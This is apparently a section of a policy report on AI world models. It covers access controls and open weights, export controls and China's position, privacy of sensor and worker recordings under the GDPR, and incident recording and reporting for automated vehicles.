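Expertise may be the hardest thing to obtain. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 employees, had fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation. They suggest borrowing academics and engineers on temporary assignments and pooling specialists in a central unit. One such federal unit, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, had completed more than 120 evaluations since 2015, partly with temporary staff. This shows a small team can serve many agencies. But the unit no longer exists, so cities may need a more secure source of help, such as a laboratory they fund jointly.

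Some of the work can be done without AI specialists. An ordinary vehicle-testing laboratory can measure braking distances and stage a child running into the road. A statistician can choose the sample and calculate the margin of error. The scarce skill is working out which situations a learned simulator is likely to get wrong. A city that can't find anyone with that skill can compensate by running more real trials in the conditions where a failure would do the most harm.

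## Restricting and widening access to models and data

Governments influence who can obtain world models, and they have two conflicting aims. They want to prevent dangerous uses, which is easier if a company runs the model on its own servers and can refuse customers. They also want to stop a few firms from controlling simulation, which is easier if developers give models and data away.

Within two weeks in November 2026, Google opened Genie 4 to paying subscribers but kept its weights private, while Nvidia, a university in Abu Dhabi and the US company Runway published weights that anyone can download.

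### Access through the developer's servers

Google has widened access to its Genie models in steps. Only trusted testers could use Genie 3 when it appeared in August 2025. In January 2026, the company offered a prototype to US adults who subscribe to its AI Ultra plan, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers announced in *Project Genie* (2026). It extended the offer to Ultra subscribers worldwide in May, according to Rivas, Herbert and Segaran's *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (2026).

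Google widened access to Genie 4 faster. On 28 October, Gangwar reported that only selected testers had access. Three weeks later, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible Ultra subscribers. The next day, Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) announced access for developers, who can connect the model to their own software. A limited preview helps safety only if testers have time to find faults and the developer has time to fix them. Three weeks may be enough for a generator of game worlds whose predecessor had been on sale for most of a year, but it would be very short for a simulator that customers will use to train machines.

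Google's *Get started with Project Genie* says users must have a personal account and an Ultra subscription and be at least 18. These requirements give the company a name and a payment record and let it close an account, but they don't show what the user is trying to do.

Content filters don't reveal a user's purpose either. Project Genie blocks explicit material and recognisable copyrighted styles, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*. But a street in which a drone practises flying looks the same whether the drone will carry medicine or explosives. Since May, users have been able to start a world from Street View images of a real place in the United States, and there is no obvious reason for a filter to block that. All video and audio from Project Genie carries SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, according to overfeed.news' *Google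 DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). The watermark could help an authority notice that a manufacturer's evidence came from Genie, but it doesn't stop anyone from using Genie to train a machine.

Some limits improve safety only by accident. Project Genie at first limited sessions to 60 seconds, a limit that Particle.news attributes to the cost of computing. Genie 3 now allows three minutes, according to overfeed.news. A regulator shouldn't count such a limit as a safeguard, because the developer will lift it when computing gets cheaper.

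### Access to the weights

All these tools depend on the developer keeping the weights private, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without an account, a filter, a watermark or a time limit. Developers of world models have made very different choices about whether to release their weights.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Google DeepMind | Withheld | Paid access through Google |
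| Cosmos | Nvidia | Open | Nvidia's own licence for the first models, with commercial use allowed |
| HunyuanWorld 1.0, forerunner of HY-World 2.0 | Tencent | Open | Tencent's own licence, which excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea |
| V-JEPA 2 | Meta | Open | Mostly the permissive MIT licence |
| PAN 2 | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Abu Dhabi | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Praxis-1 | Runway | Open | Apache 2.0 |

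gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI's IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026) describes a 29-billion-parameter model that shows the result of an action in a video of up to 20 seconds. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) presents a robot model that predicts video and movements together. Nvidia released a new generation of Cosmos the same month, according to gen-ai.news' *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026).

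Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model for any purpose, and the permission is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms. Runway would have no right to object if it learned that an army was using Praxis-1 to steer weapons. Nvidia's licence for the first Cosmos models was stricter, ending the permission of anyone who disabled the safety guardrails without adding a comparable replacement. A clause like that influences companies that could be sued, but a hostile army or a criminal group would ignore it.

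### Weapons, drones and industrial attacks

World models are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model able to guide aid through a disaster zone could also guide a weapon through it. Tran is concerned that states might develop weapons with less physical testing, that drones might navigate without satellite signals, and that attackers might find it easier to damage industrial systems. She writes mostly about what models "could" or "may" do, and notes that no comprehensive assessment of the security implications exists.

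The concern about weapons is a prediction. States already simulate weapons, but with software that specialists built for one kind of system and checked against decades of real tests. Tran worries that a general world model could replace many of these programs and help less capable states catch up. But even the best video models do badly on tests of simple physics, and Tran accepts that developers would still have to check their simulations against real tests. This weakens her argument considerably, because a state without test data, like a vehicle authority without it, can't tell a correct simulation from a wrong one. A world model might still save such a state time by helping it choose which designs to test.

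The concern about drones is better supported. Jamming regularly disrupts satellite navigation in Ukraine. Older attack drones then estimate their position from their own movement, while newer ones try to match camera images to the ground below. A world model might do better by building a fuller picture of the surroundings from the drone's sensors. Tran cites no drone that already does this, but V-JEPA 2 plans a robot arm's movements from camera images. A rescue drone in a collapsed building would need the same ability as a military one.

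Attacks on industrial systems are harder to judge. An intruder who gets into a factory's controls still has to understand the factory well enough to cause a particular physical effect. Tran expects models trained on industrial data to reduce that work, although attackers would still need information about their specific target. Her primer also gives a good reason for doubt, quoting Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs hopes to sell such models to industry, as saying that no technique yet exists for building a complete model of a jet engine, a steel mill or a chemical factory.

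These concerns call for different restrictions. Navigation is a general skill, so a rule that kept it from military drones would probably keep it from delivery drones as well. A model of a chemical factory depends on sensor readings that the factory's owner can keep secret.

Restricting access too tightly can also create security risks. Zhang and colleagues warn of "false readiness", when a simulated exercise makes a plan or a weapon look readier than it is. An army that trains in a proprietary simulator, possibly owned by a foreign company, may be unable to inspect it for such errors or replace it. Allies that train in incompatible simulators may struggle to operate together.

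### Why chip controls may miss the scarce input

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Zhang and colleagues note that controls on AI have focused on computing power and, briefly, on model weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California also uses. The start-up's driving simulator is far too small to reach that threshold. The rule also exempted open weights, and US export controls generally don't apply to technology that is already public. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule.

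*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two feedback loops in China's AI strategy. In the digital loop, Chinese companies publish cheap open models, developers around the world adapt them, and the adaptations help improve the next models. In the physical loop, factories and robots use AI, and data from their work improve that AI. Controls on advanced chips affect the physical loop much less than the digital one, because small models for specific factory tasks can run on modest hardware.

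A rough calculation shows why the size of the model matters. Suppose a controlled chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and an uncontrolled chip performs a quarter as many. The table compares the driving simulator, which took 1.2 × 10²² operations to train, with xAI's language model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Luong. (The chip speeds and numbers of chips are invented.)

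| Training | Controlled chips | Uncontrolled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator, 100 chips | 3.5 days | 14 days |
| Grok 4, 100,000 chips | 145 days | 19 months |

The control delays the language model by more than a year and the simulator by less than two weeks.

Some world models are much larger. Luong lists 9,000 trillion tokens of training data for one of Nvidia's first Cosmos models, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Chip controls could seriously slow a Chinese company that tried to repeat that training. But Nvidia has published the weights, so the company can adapt the finished model with far less computing power. An American developer's open release can therefore make American chip controls less effective.

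Action-labelled data are harder to obtain quickly, because they accumulate only as fast as machines work, and faster chips don't speed up the recording. V-JEPA 2 needed 62 hours of recordings, which a single robot arm could produce in eight working days. But a general-purpose robot needs recordings from many places and tasks, including rare ones. A company with 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day records 16,000 hours daily. A start-up with ten robots working eight hours a day needs 200 days to record as much.

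### Whether China is ahead

Tran claims that China holds "a deliberate, state-backed lead" in world models. The state backing is real. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, describe a nationwide move towards embodied AI as a route to artificial general intelligence. Wendy Chang, Rebecca Arcesati and Altynay Junusova give details in *Embodied AI: China's Ambitious Path to Transform Its Robotics Industry* (2026), a report from the German research institute MERICS. National and regional funds plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (€120 billion) over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some local governments pay up to 30 per cent of the cost of automation projects. Training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate robot data for start-ups.

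China's factories also installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 per cent of the world total, and its companies made about 90 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. But these figures overstate China's advantage in data, because most of the industrial robots are fixed machines that do one job. A world model would learn very little about other actions from a million recordings of a welding arm repeating one movement.

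Luong's main example of factory data has a similar weakness. Cameras in a Guangdong factory helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than a million yuan a year. The images are useful for finding defects, but a picture of a finished part doesn't show what would have happened if a robot had gripped it differently.

Chinese companies also have trouble sharing the data they have. Luong reports that China's data security law limits sharing between companies, and that a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Chang and colleagues write that robot makers use different hardware and software, so one company's recordings may be of little use to another.

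The US appears to lead in models and software. Most major Chinese humanoid makers use Nvidia's products, including its simulation software and its Jetson modules, small computers that go inside robots. Chinese developers still look to US research for breakthroughs in robot intelligence, according to Chang and colleagues. The founder of the Chinese company UBTech considers humanoids in factories only half as efficient as people. China's lead is therefore in manufacturing and deployment, but it could extend to world models if Chinese robots start to produce more varied data.

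The Jetson modules would be an obvious target for new controls. Chang and colleagues noted in April 2026 that US rules had not focused on such chips, which are powerful enough to run a robot but poorly suited to training large models. A ban would hurt Chinese robot makers now, but it would also give them a stronger reason to switch to domestic chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud plans to open-source its Ascend-based world model for robots* (2026) reports that Huawei has already built a world model for its own Ascend chips. The planned release shows that Chinese companies are preparing to do without Nvidia's chips, though it doesn't show that Huawei's model or chips are as good as Nvidia's.

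Luong suggests that Congress look beyond chips. It could extend the Genesis Mission to manufacturing and logistics. This US programme brings 17 national laboratories together with industry and universities to use AI in science. Congress could also demand something in return for hosting Chinese models on American download sites, because these models benefit from other people's improvements while Chinese law restricts the data that may leave the country. Extending the Genesis Mission seems more promising, because it would produce data that American developers lack. Conditions on hosting would be easy to avoid, since anyone can copy a public file to a site in another country.

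### Sharing data, computing power and simulators

Zhang and colleagues are also concerned about the scarcity of action-labelled data, but mainly because it favours companies that already have many machines at work. Each robot or vehicle such a company deploys brings in data that its competitors can't buy or collect from the web. The public spending in their framework is meant to provide alternatives:

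- public pools of robot movements, recordings of people operating robots remotely, and other action-labelled data
- computing power for researchers and smaller developers
- public simulation environments for uses such as disaster response, which many agencies need but few can afford alone
- continued support for open weights, training methods and evaluation tools.

Much of this would go through the National AI Research Resource, a programme led by the National Science Foundation that began as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers computing power, data and AI models. Sector agencies would provide test sites, and states would support real-world trials through their purchasing. Computing power is the easiest of these resources to share, because a university can use the same chips as a carmaker.

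Data are much harder to share. A recording is useful only if other people know which robot made it, how its joints and cameras were arranged, and exactly when each command took effect. Suppose a camera's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind the clock that records an arm's commands. An arm moving at half a metre a second would then appear 25 mm from its true position. That error is larger than a whole tap of the cup in the first example, so a model trained on the recording would learn the wrong effect for each action. A public pool therefore needs storage, common formats and staff to check the data it receives.

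Companies also have little reason to give away their best data. They might contribute thousands of records of ordinary successes but withhold those of rare failures, which are more valuable for training and more embarrassing. Governments could pay specifically for failure records or require them in public contracts. For example, a city that buys driverless shuttles could require the vendor to contribute its records of emergency stops on wet roads, with personal data removed.

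Foreign competitors and armies could also use a fully public pool of data. But domestic developers can benefit from foreign data too, since the Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training data. A sensible compromise would be to publish recordings of ordinary tasks such as folding clothes or stacking boxes, and limit access to data from power stations, ports or military sites.

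Shared simulators would free small companies and public agencies from depending on a vendor. However, every developer that trains systems in the same public simulation of a city inherits its mistakes. Governments could reduce this risk by supporting more than one simulator and reserving some for testing.

### Whether developers should publish weights

Open weights make outside testing much easier. An evaluator can keep a copy of the exact model version, run it thousands of times and look for conditions in which it fails, without asking the developer's permission. When Sora 2's physics score fell sharply in late 2025, outsiders could not go back to the earlier version to find out why, because its weights were not open.

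Publishing weights also helps smaller companies compete. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) argues that robot data are too scarce and expensive to collect on the scale a general-purpose controller needs, while video is practically unlimited. Runway sells video models, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but its results offer some support. Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 episodes on an Nvidia benchmark, compared with 42.9 per cent for its rival FLUX 3 Action and 36.8 per cent for a Cosmos 3 model. The lead over FLUX could be chance. More importantly, a robot that fails over half the time isn't ready for work. A company that wants to improve it will probably need recordings from its own machines, so free weights reduce the advantage of companies with large fleets but don't remove it.

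Users of a model with free weights may still depend on its developer's hardware. Nvidia gives Cosmos away and sells the chips that developers run it on, so each new user is also a potential customer. Huawei has a similar reason to publish a model built for its Ascend chips. A government that wants to limit concentration should check whether an open model runs well on more than one company's hardware.

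The main drawback of open release is that nobody can reverse it. Suppose a developer discovers that its world model gives wet roads too much grip. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the faulty version for every customer on the same day. If the weights are public, it can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch. The fault may also survive in models others have built from the original. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the download site Hugging Face. A world-model developer with 1 percent as many would have more than 1,000 models to trace.

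Regulators can't recall a world model's weights once they are released, but they can still protect the public from faults in lawful products. A vehicle authority, for example, can refuse evidence produced with a faulty version of the model and order the recall of shuttles whose software was trained in it. These powers don't protect against hostile users, who don't apply for approval.

How much a release helps hostile users depends on what they can already download. Now that PAN 2, Cosmos 3 and Praxis-1 are public, withholding another general model of similar ability would inconvenience honest users more than hostile ones. Withholding makes more sense for a model trained on data nobody else has, such as sensor records from power stations or results of weapons tests. A general model far more capable than the public ones also deserves caution. Its developer could give it to selected partners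 first, as Runway did with Praxis-1 for about two months, and use the time to look for dangerous abilities as well as ordinary faults.

| Tool | Risk it addresses | What it can't do once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | Faults and misuse the developer hasn't foreseen | Retrieve copies if testers later find a fault |
| User checks | Use by children, anonymous users or banned customers | Identify people who run the model on their own computers |
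| Content filters and watermarks | Illegal or deceptive content | Work after a user removes them |
| Licence terms | Uses the developer prohibits | Stop users who ignore the licence or whom no court can reach |
| Withheld weights | Copying, alteration and unsupervised use | Protect anything except later versions |
| Export controls on chips | Training of very large models by rival states | Prevent the adaptation of a finished model on modest hardware |
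| Export controls on weights | Transfer of closed models to rival states | Apply to a file that anyone can download |
| Public data and computing power | Control of scarce inputs by a few firms | Stop hostile users from combining public data with the model |
| Shared simulators | Dependence on a vendor's simulator | Correct faults in copies that others have changed |
| Open weights | Dependence on one developer, and faults that outsiders can't look for | Reverse the release |

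## Protecting people whose surroundings are modelled

The public pools of robot data that Zhang and colleagues propose would also contain recordings of people. A robot that learns to load a dishwasher from a human demonstration films the demonstrator and whatever is in the background, such as family photographs or a box of pills. It keeps sensing once it is at work, because it has to detect people to avoid hurting them. CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI*, a law firm's guide to the European rules, points out that a traditional safety scanner sends a single bit of information when somebody enters a protected area. A robot that works beside people produces detailed images and depth measurements of everyone nearby, and its maker may want to use this data to train the next version.

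Models of whole buildings and streets need similar data, often from many sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues worry less about the recordings than about what a system can infer from them, even if nobody labelled that information. The inferences below are illustrative.

| Place | Typical data | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Video, sound, depth measurements, floor plan | When the residents sleep, and whether a couple has stopped sharing a bedroom |
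| Hospital | Times from patient records, badge locations, ceiling sensors | That a member of staff visits the cancer ward every third week as a patient |
| Workplace | Robot routes, camera images, machine movements | How fast each person works and when they take breaks |
| Street | Vehicle cameras and locations | Who visits a mosque, a clinic or a union office |

### What sensors give away

Sensors that take no pictures can still reveal what people are doing. *PrivateHub* (2026) used air-quality monitors in two offices to measure carbon dioxide, dust, light, sound level, humidity and temperature. From these readings, a program recognised the occupants' activities, including three that people commonly consider private, with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy. The program would probably do worse in a crowded ward, where many people affect the same readings.

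Removing the labels from a robot's map doesn't make it anonymous either. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, gave simulated household robots three maps of each home, each with a different amount of detail. The robots found their way equally well with all three. An attacker with a slightly altered copy of a map could pick out the matching home between 53 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the version. The least detailed map wasn't the safest, and in a second set of simulated houses two of the versions swapped places in the safety ranking. The attacker's copy came from the same scan, so the test doesn't show how easily someone could match two scans made months apart.

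Some changes to shared data can protect privacy with almost no effect on a robot's performance. When Xu and Ayday replaced the name of the object a robot had to find with a region of the room, the robot still succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, while the attacker could rarely identify the object. A regulator should ask developers to try to infer private information from their own data before sharing them, because deleting a fixed list of fields would leave much of the risk in place.

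Video reveals more, though some claims about it are too strong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, had AI models guess personal details from 508 everyday videos and described the results as "superhuman". The model with the best score for occupation got 77 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for human judges, but it declined to answer 96.5 per cent of the time. Another model, which answered about three-quarters of the time, got 35 per cent right and was worse than people at guessing age. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Regulators have little other evidence. *Position* (2025), a paper about language models, found that only 5.8 per cent of published privacy research studied inferences of this kind.

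### Recordings, trained models and replicas

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It applies more clearly to some parts of a world model system than to others.

| Part | Example | Does the GDPR cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | Video of a hospital corridor | Plainly, if anyone in it is identifiable |
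| Trained model | Network weights that predict how patients move | Only if someone could realistically get personal data out of it |
| Continuously updated replica | Live floor plan with a dot for each nurse | Yes for the hospital, which has the staff rota, but perhaps not for an outsider who can't identify anyone |

Data protection law applies most clearly to recordings, and it covers more of them than many engineers expect. CMS explains that three-dimensional scans without colour can still show a person's build and way of walking, and that a floor plan is personal data if someone can link it to the occupant. The GDPR's exemption for purely private activities at home covers the person who buys a household robot, but not the manufacturer that processes the robot's data on its own servers.

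The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test for trained models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data, intentionally or not, through queries. A video model would fail if someone gave it an image of an empty ward and it generated a real patient's face. A company that deploys a model containing personal data should also check that the developer trained it lawfully.

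The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) help with replicas, although their examples are about simpler data. In one, a company records the locations of its taxis only to plan better routes, but the data also relate to the drivers if the records show when each driver takes a break. The same reasoning would apply to a replica in which nurses appear as dots. The draft also warns that people in old data tend to become easier to identify. A city that publishes a supposedly anonymous replica of its streets can't retrieve the copies if people in it become identifiable.

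US state laws vary. California's Consumer Privacy Act covers information that a company could reasonably link to a person or household, including inferences it draws to build a profile. Since 2025, the Act has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. But the Act applies mainly to larger for-profit companies, so it wouldn't cover a city that runs a replica of its own streets. Illinois requires written consent before a company scans the geometry of someone's face, but a robot that only detects a person and brakes may not make such a scan.

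According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), the French regulator CNIL published a recommendation in June on location data from connected vehicles, addressed to manufacturers and fleet managers among others. The recommendation covers data on where a car has been, but not what the carmaker may do with footage of pedestrians.

The EU may also make it easier to train models on personal data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states agreed in October on a text that would expressly let developers rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent. Many developers already do this, but whether they are allowed to is disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so recordings of homes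 and wards would remain covered.

### Why developers want to keep everything

Data minimisation, a principle of the GDPR, requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Developers of a simulator often don't know which data they need until they have built it. A hospital might assume that it needs to record only patients' movements, then discover that it also needs data on relatives, because those waiting in a corridor slow down trolleys.

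*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, offers a stronger argument for collecting more data. It argues that the diversity of a model's training data limits how well the model handles new situations, and that the most important failures may never appear in a fixed set of recordings. If so, any deleted recording might have been useful. This is persuasive for a general-purpose robot but much weaker for a model of one emergency department, which doesn't have to work anywhere else.

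Zhang and colleagues propose applying data minimisation in stages. Developers would first collect the data they need to explore and build the simulator, then validate it. After that, they would keep raw sensor data only for validation and delete what they do not need. Under the EDPB's draft, companies would have a reason to cooperate, because promptly anonymising data and deleting the originals counts in their favour when they rely on a legitimate interest.

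However, the proposal has no deadline for deleting recordings, and a developer could describe almost any recording as useful for validation. A world model also needs validating again after every update, so the developer might never have to delete the last recordings.

Developers can revalidate a world model without keeping most of their raw recordings. After a software update, they can reuse measurements from the old recordings, such as the shuttle's braking distances. If the place changes, they need new recordings because the old ones no longer describe it. But stored measurements can't reveal every fault; waiting times alone, for example, won't show that trolleys are blocking each other. It therefore makes sense to keep a small sample of raw recordings, with a fixed date for deleting or replacing it.

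Deleting recordings also makes safety harder to check, because an inspector may later want to know whether the validation data were in the training set, or why the model makes a particular mistake. Before deleting anything, developers should record which days' recordings they used for training. Deletion doesn't remove what the model has already learned, so the EDPB's test for trained models still applies.

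### A hospital models its emergency department

Zhang and colleagues mention a hospital that simulates how patients and staff would move through a redesigned emergency department at quiet and busy times. They don't describe the data, so the details here are invented.

The hospital can start with times it already records. In queueing theory, Little's law states that

L = λW

where L is the average number of people present, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is how long they stay on average. If 12 patients arrive an hour and stay 3.5 hours, the department holds 42 patients on average. No camera is needed to work this out. But patient records don't show relatives, blocked corridors or how far nurses walk, so the hospital also installs ceiling depth sensors and records for 12 weeks. Before training starts, it sets aside 14 of the 84 days for validation, two for each day of the week.

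| Data | Who appears | What the hospital keeps after validation |
|---|---|---|
| Times of arrival, triage, X-ray and departure | Patients | Average durations for large groups |
| Depth recordings | Patients, relatives, staff, ambulance crews, police officers | The 14 validation days, until the new department has supplied its own |
| Staff badge locations | Nurses, doctors, cleaners | Typical walking times for each role, without badge numbers |
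| Sound | Nobody, because the hospital doesn't record it | Nothing |

The hospital deletes five-sixths of the depth recordings as soon as the simulator passes its tests, and keeps the other 14 days. When the redesigned department opens, the hospital records for another two weeks, checks the simulator's predictions and deletes the 14 days it kept. Until then, those recordings show who went into which treatment room, so they are health data if anyone can identify the patients. The GDPR requires a special justification for using health data, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough. A supplier that wanted the recordings to improve its other products would need its own justification, and could also gain data that its competitors can't get.

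The replica needs rules as well. Planners and architects need to see how crowds form on a typical Monday, so the hospital can give them a replica without a live feed. If managers later want a live version to run the department, the hospital should assess that separately as a new purpose. Nobody should be able to search for one person's movements, and supervisors shouldn't be able to use the replica to rate individual nurses.

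Showing only averages isn't enough to enforce this. Suppose the replica answers questions only about groups of at least ten patients. A user asks for the average stay of the 11 patients who arrived in a particular hour, which is 4 hours, then for the average among the ten of them under 90, which is 3.5 hours. The remaining patient must have stayed

11 × 4 − 10 × 3.5 = 9 hours

Anyone who knows which elderly neighbour went to hospital that evening has now learned something about that neighbour's health. The hospital can prevent this by offering a fixed set of reports instead of open-ended queries, and by logging who requests them.

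The EDPB's draft also suggests a way to test the trained model. The hospital trains it once with a patient's records and once without them. If both versions predict that people over 80 with a broken hip wait five hours, the prediction reflects a general pattern. If only the first version predicts that a man of 47 will arrive with chest pain every second Friday, the prediction reveals something about him. Retraining the model for every patient would be expensive, so the hospital could test only those with the most unusual records.

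### Simulating streets instead of filming them again

World models can also protect privacy. Zhang and colleagues expect that developers of self-driving cars could use simulated roads for more of their training and testing, and so collect less footage of public streets. Suppose a company updates its driving software 12 times a year and films for 200 car-days each time, or 2,400 car-days a year. If it instead filmed for 200 car-days to build a simulator and 10 more to check each update, it would need 320 car-days, 87 per cent fewer.

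The benefit depends on what the company does with its working fleet. A driverless taxi needs its cameras to drive, whether or not its maker owns a simulator, so the gain in privacy comes mainly from storing less footage. German case law on dashboard cameras provides a useful model. CMS reports that continuous recording without an incident is unlawful, while a short recording that the camera keeps only after an incident may be justified. Such a camera constantly overwrites its last few seconds or minutes of footage. Accident investigators may need longer records, but they don't need footage of every pedestrian the car passed that day.

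Regulators could ask a company that wants to film a street again why it can't use its simulator instead. They should also prevent the simulator from becoming a live record of the street, since modelling how pedestrians cross a road doesn't require information about who is crossing it now.

### Workers who teach the machines

Some people are recorded for their skills. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, India, for $90 a month. She had worn a camera on her head or body at work three times so that robots could learn her movements. She told NPR that the company hadn't explained why it was filming her, and that she learned the reason from the reporter.

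Privacy law would give a worker in the EU more protection, including a right to know the purpose of the recordings. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a say over equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. According to CMS, this typically includes robots that sense their surroundings, because a fleet's data also show employees' routes and working speed. A works council can therefore negotiate who sees the recordings and when the employer deletes them.

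Privacy law protects a worker's identity but not their skill. If the employer blurs every face and removes every name, the recordings may become anonymous, but a robot can still learn from the workers' hand movements. Zhang and colleagues warn that this transfers knowledge of how to run a plant or lift a load with a crane from workers to the companies that build the models. They ask whether workers should have a role in how such systems enter the workplace, but don't specify one.

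A collective agreement could fill much of this gap. It could require the employer to explain the purpose before recording, let workers refuse without penalty, keep training footage out of appraisals, and pay for the recordings separately from the shift. Payment could continue for as long as the company uses or sells a model trained on the recordings. A worker on $90 a month has little power to demand such terms, so a union or a legal minimum would have to secure them. Zhang and colleagues expect that an organisation can gradually lose the ability to do a job without the system, which also gives employers a reason to keep some people practising the work by hand.

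## Recording failures and assigning responsibility after deployment

Employers need people who can still do a job by hand because a machine can fail after passing every test. A fault that affects one shuttle trip in 100,000 would probably not appear in a thousand test trips, but it would occur about once a week in a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a week. Zhang and colleagues expect even strong tests to miss some rare conditions, so they want authorities to monitor systems in use and revise their standards when incident reports reveal a failure.

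The surroundings also change. A road crew can close a lane overnight that was open in every recording a simulator learned from. An update can also introduce a new fault, which tests of earlier versions could not have revealed. This probably happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, an official notice of a defect, covers driving software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version replaced it on 5 November. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo discovered this by monitoring its cars in service.

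### What to record

Stanford Law School extends the time-stamped record that Zhang and colleagues propose. Besides what a machine perceived, inferred and did, the record would include the model and simulator versions, human interventions and the decisions of any safety layer, meaning separate software that can overrule the main system. For a car approaching a closed motorway lane, part of such a record might look like this:

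| Entry | Invented example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07.3 | The order of events |
| Perceived | 14 cones, the nearest 90 metres ahead | Whether the car detected the closure |
| Inferred state | Right-hand lane open, 80 per cent certain | How it interpreted the cones |
| Action | Move into the right-hand lane at 95 km/h | What it did |
| Versions | Driving software 8.2, trained in simulator 5.1 | Which other cars may share the fault |
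| Safety layer | No intervention | Whether a backup should have stopped the car |
| Human intervention | Remote assistant replied after 6 seconds | Whether a person could have prevented the error |

A car on the road doesn't run the simulator that trained it, so the manufacturer has to keep a register linking each software release to the simulator versions used to train and test it. If simulator 5.1 turns out to let cars drive between cones without consequences, the register can be used to find every vehicle that may have learned to do so.

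Existing recorders store much less. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a device that records when the system switches on or off, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The device must identify the software version, but its clock only needs to be accurate to within a second, and a car at 104 km/h travels 29 metres in that time. Its records can show whether a person or the system was driving, but not why the system drove into a closed lane.

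### When the inferred state is a list of numbers

The software can log the entry "right-hand lane open" only if it has a readable description of the lane. A JEPA model may have only a vector, in which no single number stands for an open lane.

Tran argues that when such a system fails, investigators can examine only the consequence, because there is no output to inspect. If the model has learned to ignore the stripes on the cones, investigators can't recover them from a log of its vectors. The record therefore has to include the original camera images, at least for the seconds around an incident.

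Tran's conclusion is a little too pessimistic if the manufacturer keeps those images and the exact model. Engineers can collect thousands of vectors from scenes with open and closed lanes, train a small program called a probe to tell the two kinds of scene apart, and apply it to the vector from the incident. If the probe classifies the lane as closed, the vector probably contained that information, but the controller may not have used it.

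The engineers can check whether the cones affected the system's choice of movement by erasing them from the images and running the system again. If it chooses the same movement, the cones didn't affect its choice. Neither method gives a complete explanation. Zhang and colleagues consider human oversight imperative where the stakes are highest, because these models remain only partly interpretable.

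### What manufacturers already have to report

Part 5 of the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles and the US crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025, both set deadlines according to how serious an event is.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Part 5 | Collision with an injury that needs medical attention, an airbag deployment or serious damage | Without delay |
| EU, Part 5 | Certain other safety problems that the manufacturer has to fix | One month |
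| EU, Part 5 | Summary of events in service | Yearly |
| US order | Serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sets off an airbag | Five days |
| US order | Other crash with more than $1,000 of property damage | Monthly |

UN Regulation No. 185 will also provide for monitoring in service and data storage.

The urgent reporting deadlines apply only after a collision. A car that drives through a row of cones without hitting anything doesn't trigger the US order, and in Europe it would trigger the one-month deadline at most. Engineers can learn as much from such an event as from a crash, because it may be only luck that no worker was in the lane. Regulators should add triggers that don't depend on harm, such as entering a closed road, leaving the operational design domain or needing the safety layer to intervene.

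Yearly reports are too slow for this purpose. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, published in February 2026, covers safety drivers' interventions on test vehicles from December 2024 to November 2025. An intervention at the start of that period became public more than 14 months later. The state has since adopted wider reporting duties, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The new rules also let officials declare an emergency zone that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid. This safeguard is useful because it doesn't depend on the car detecting the emergency.

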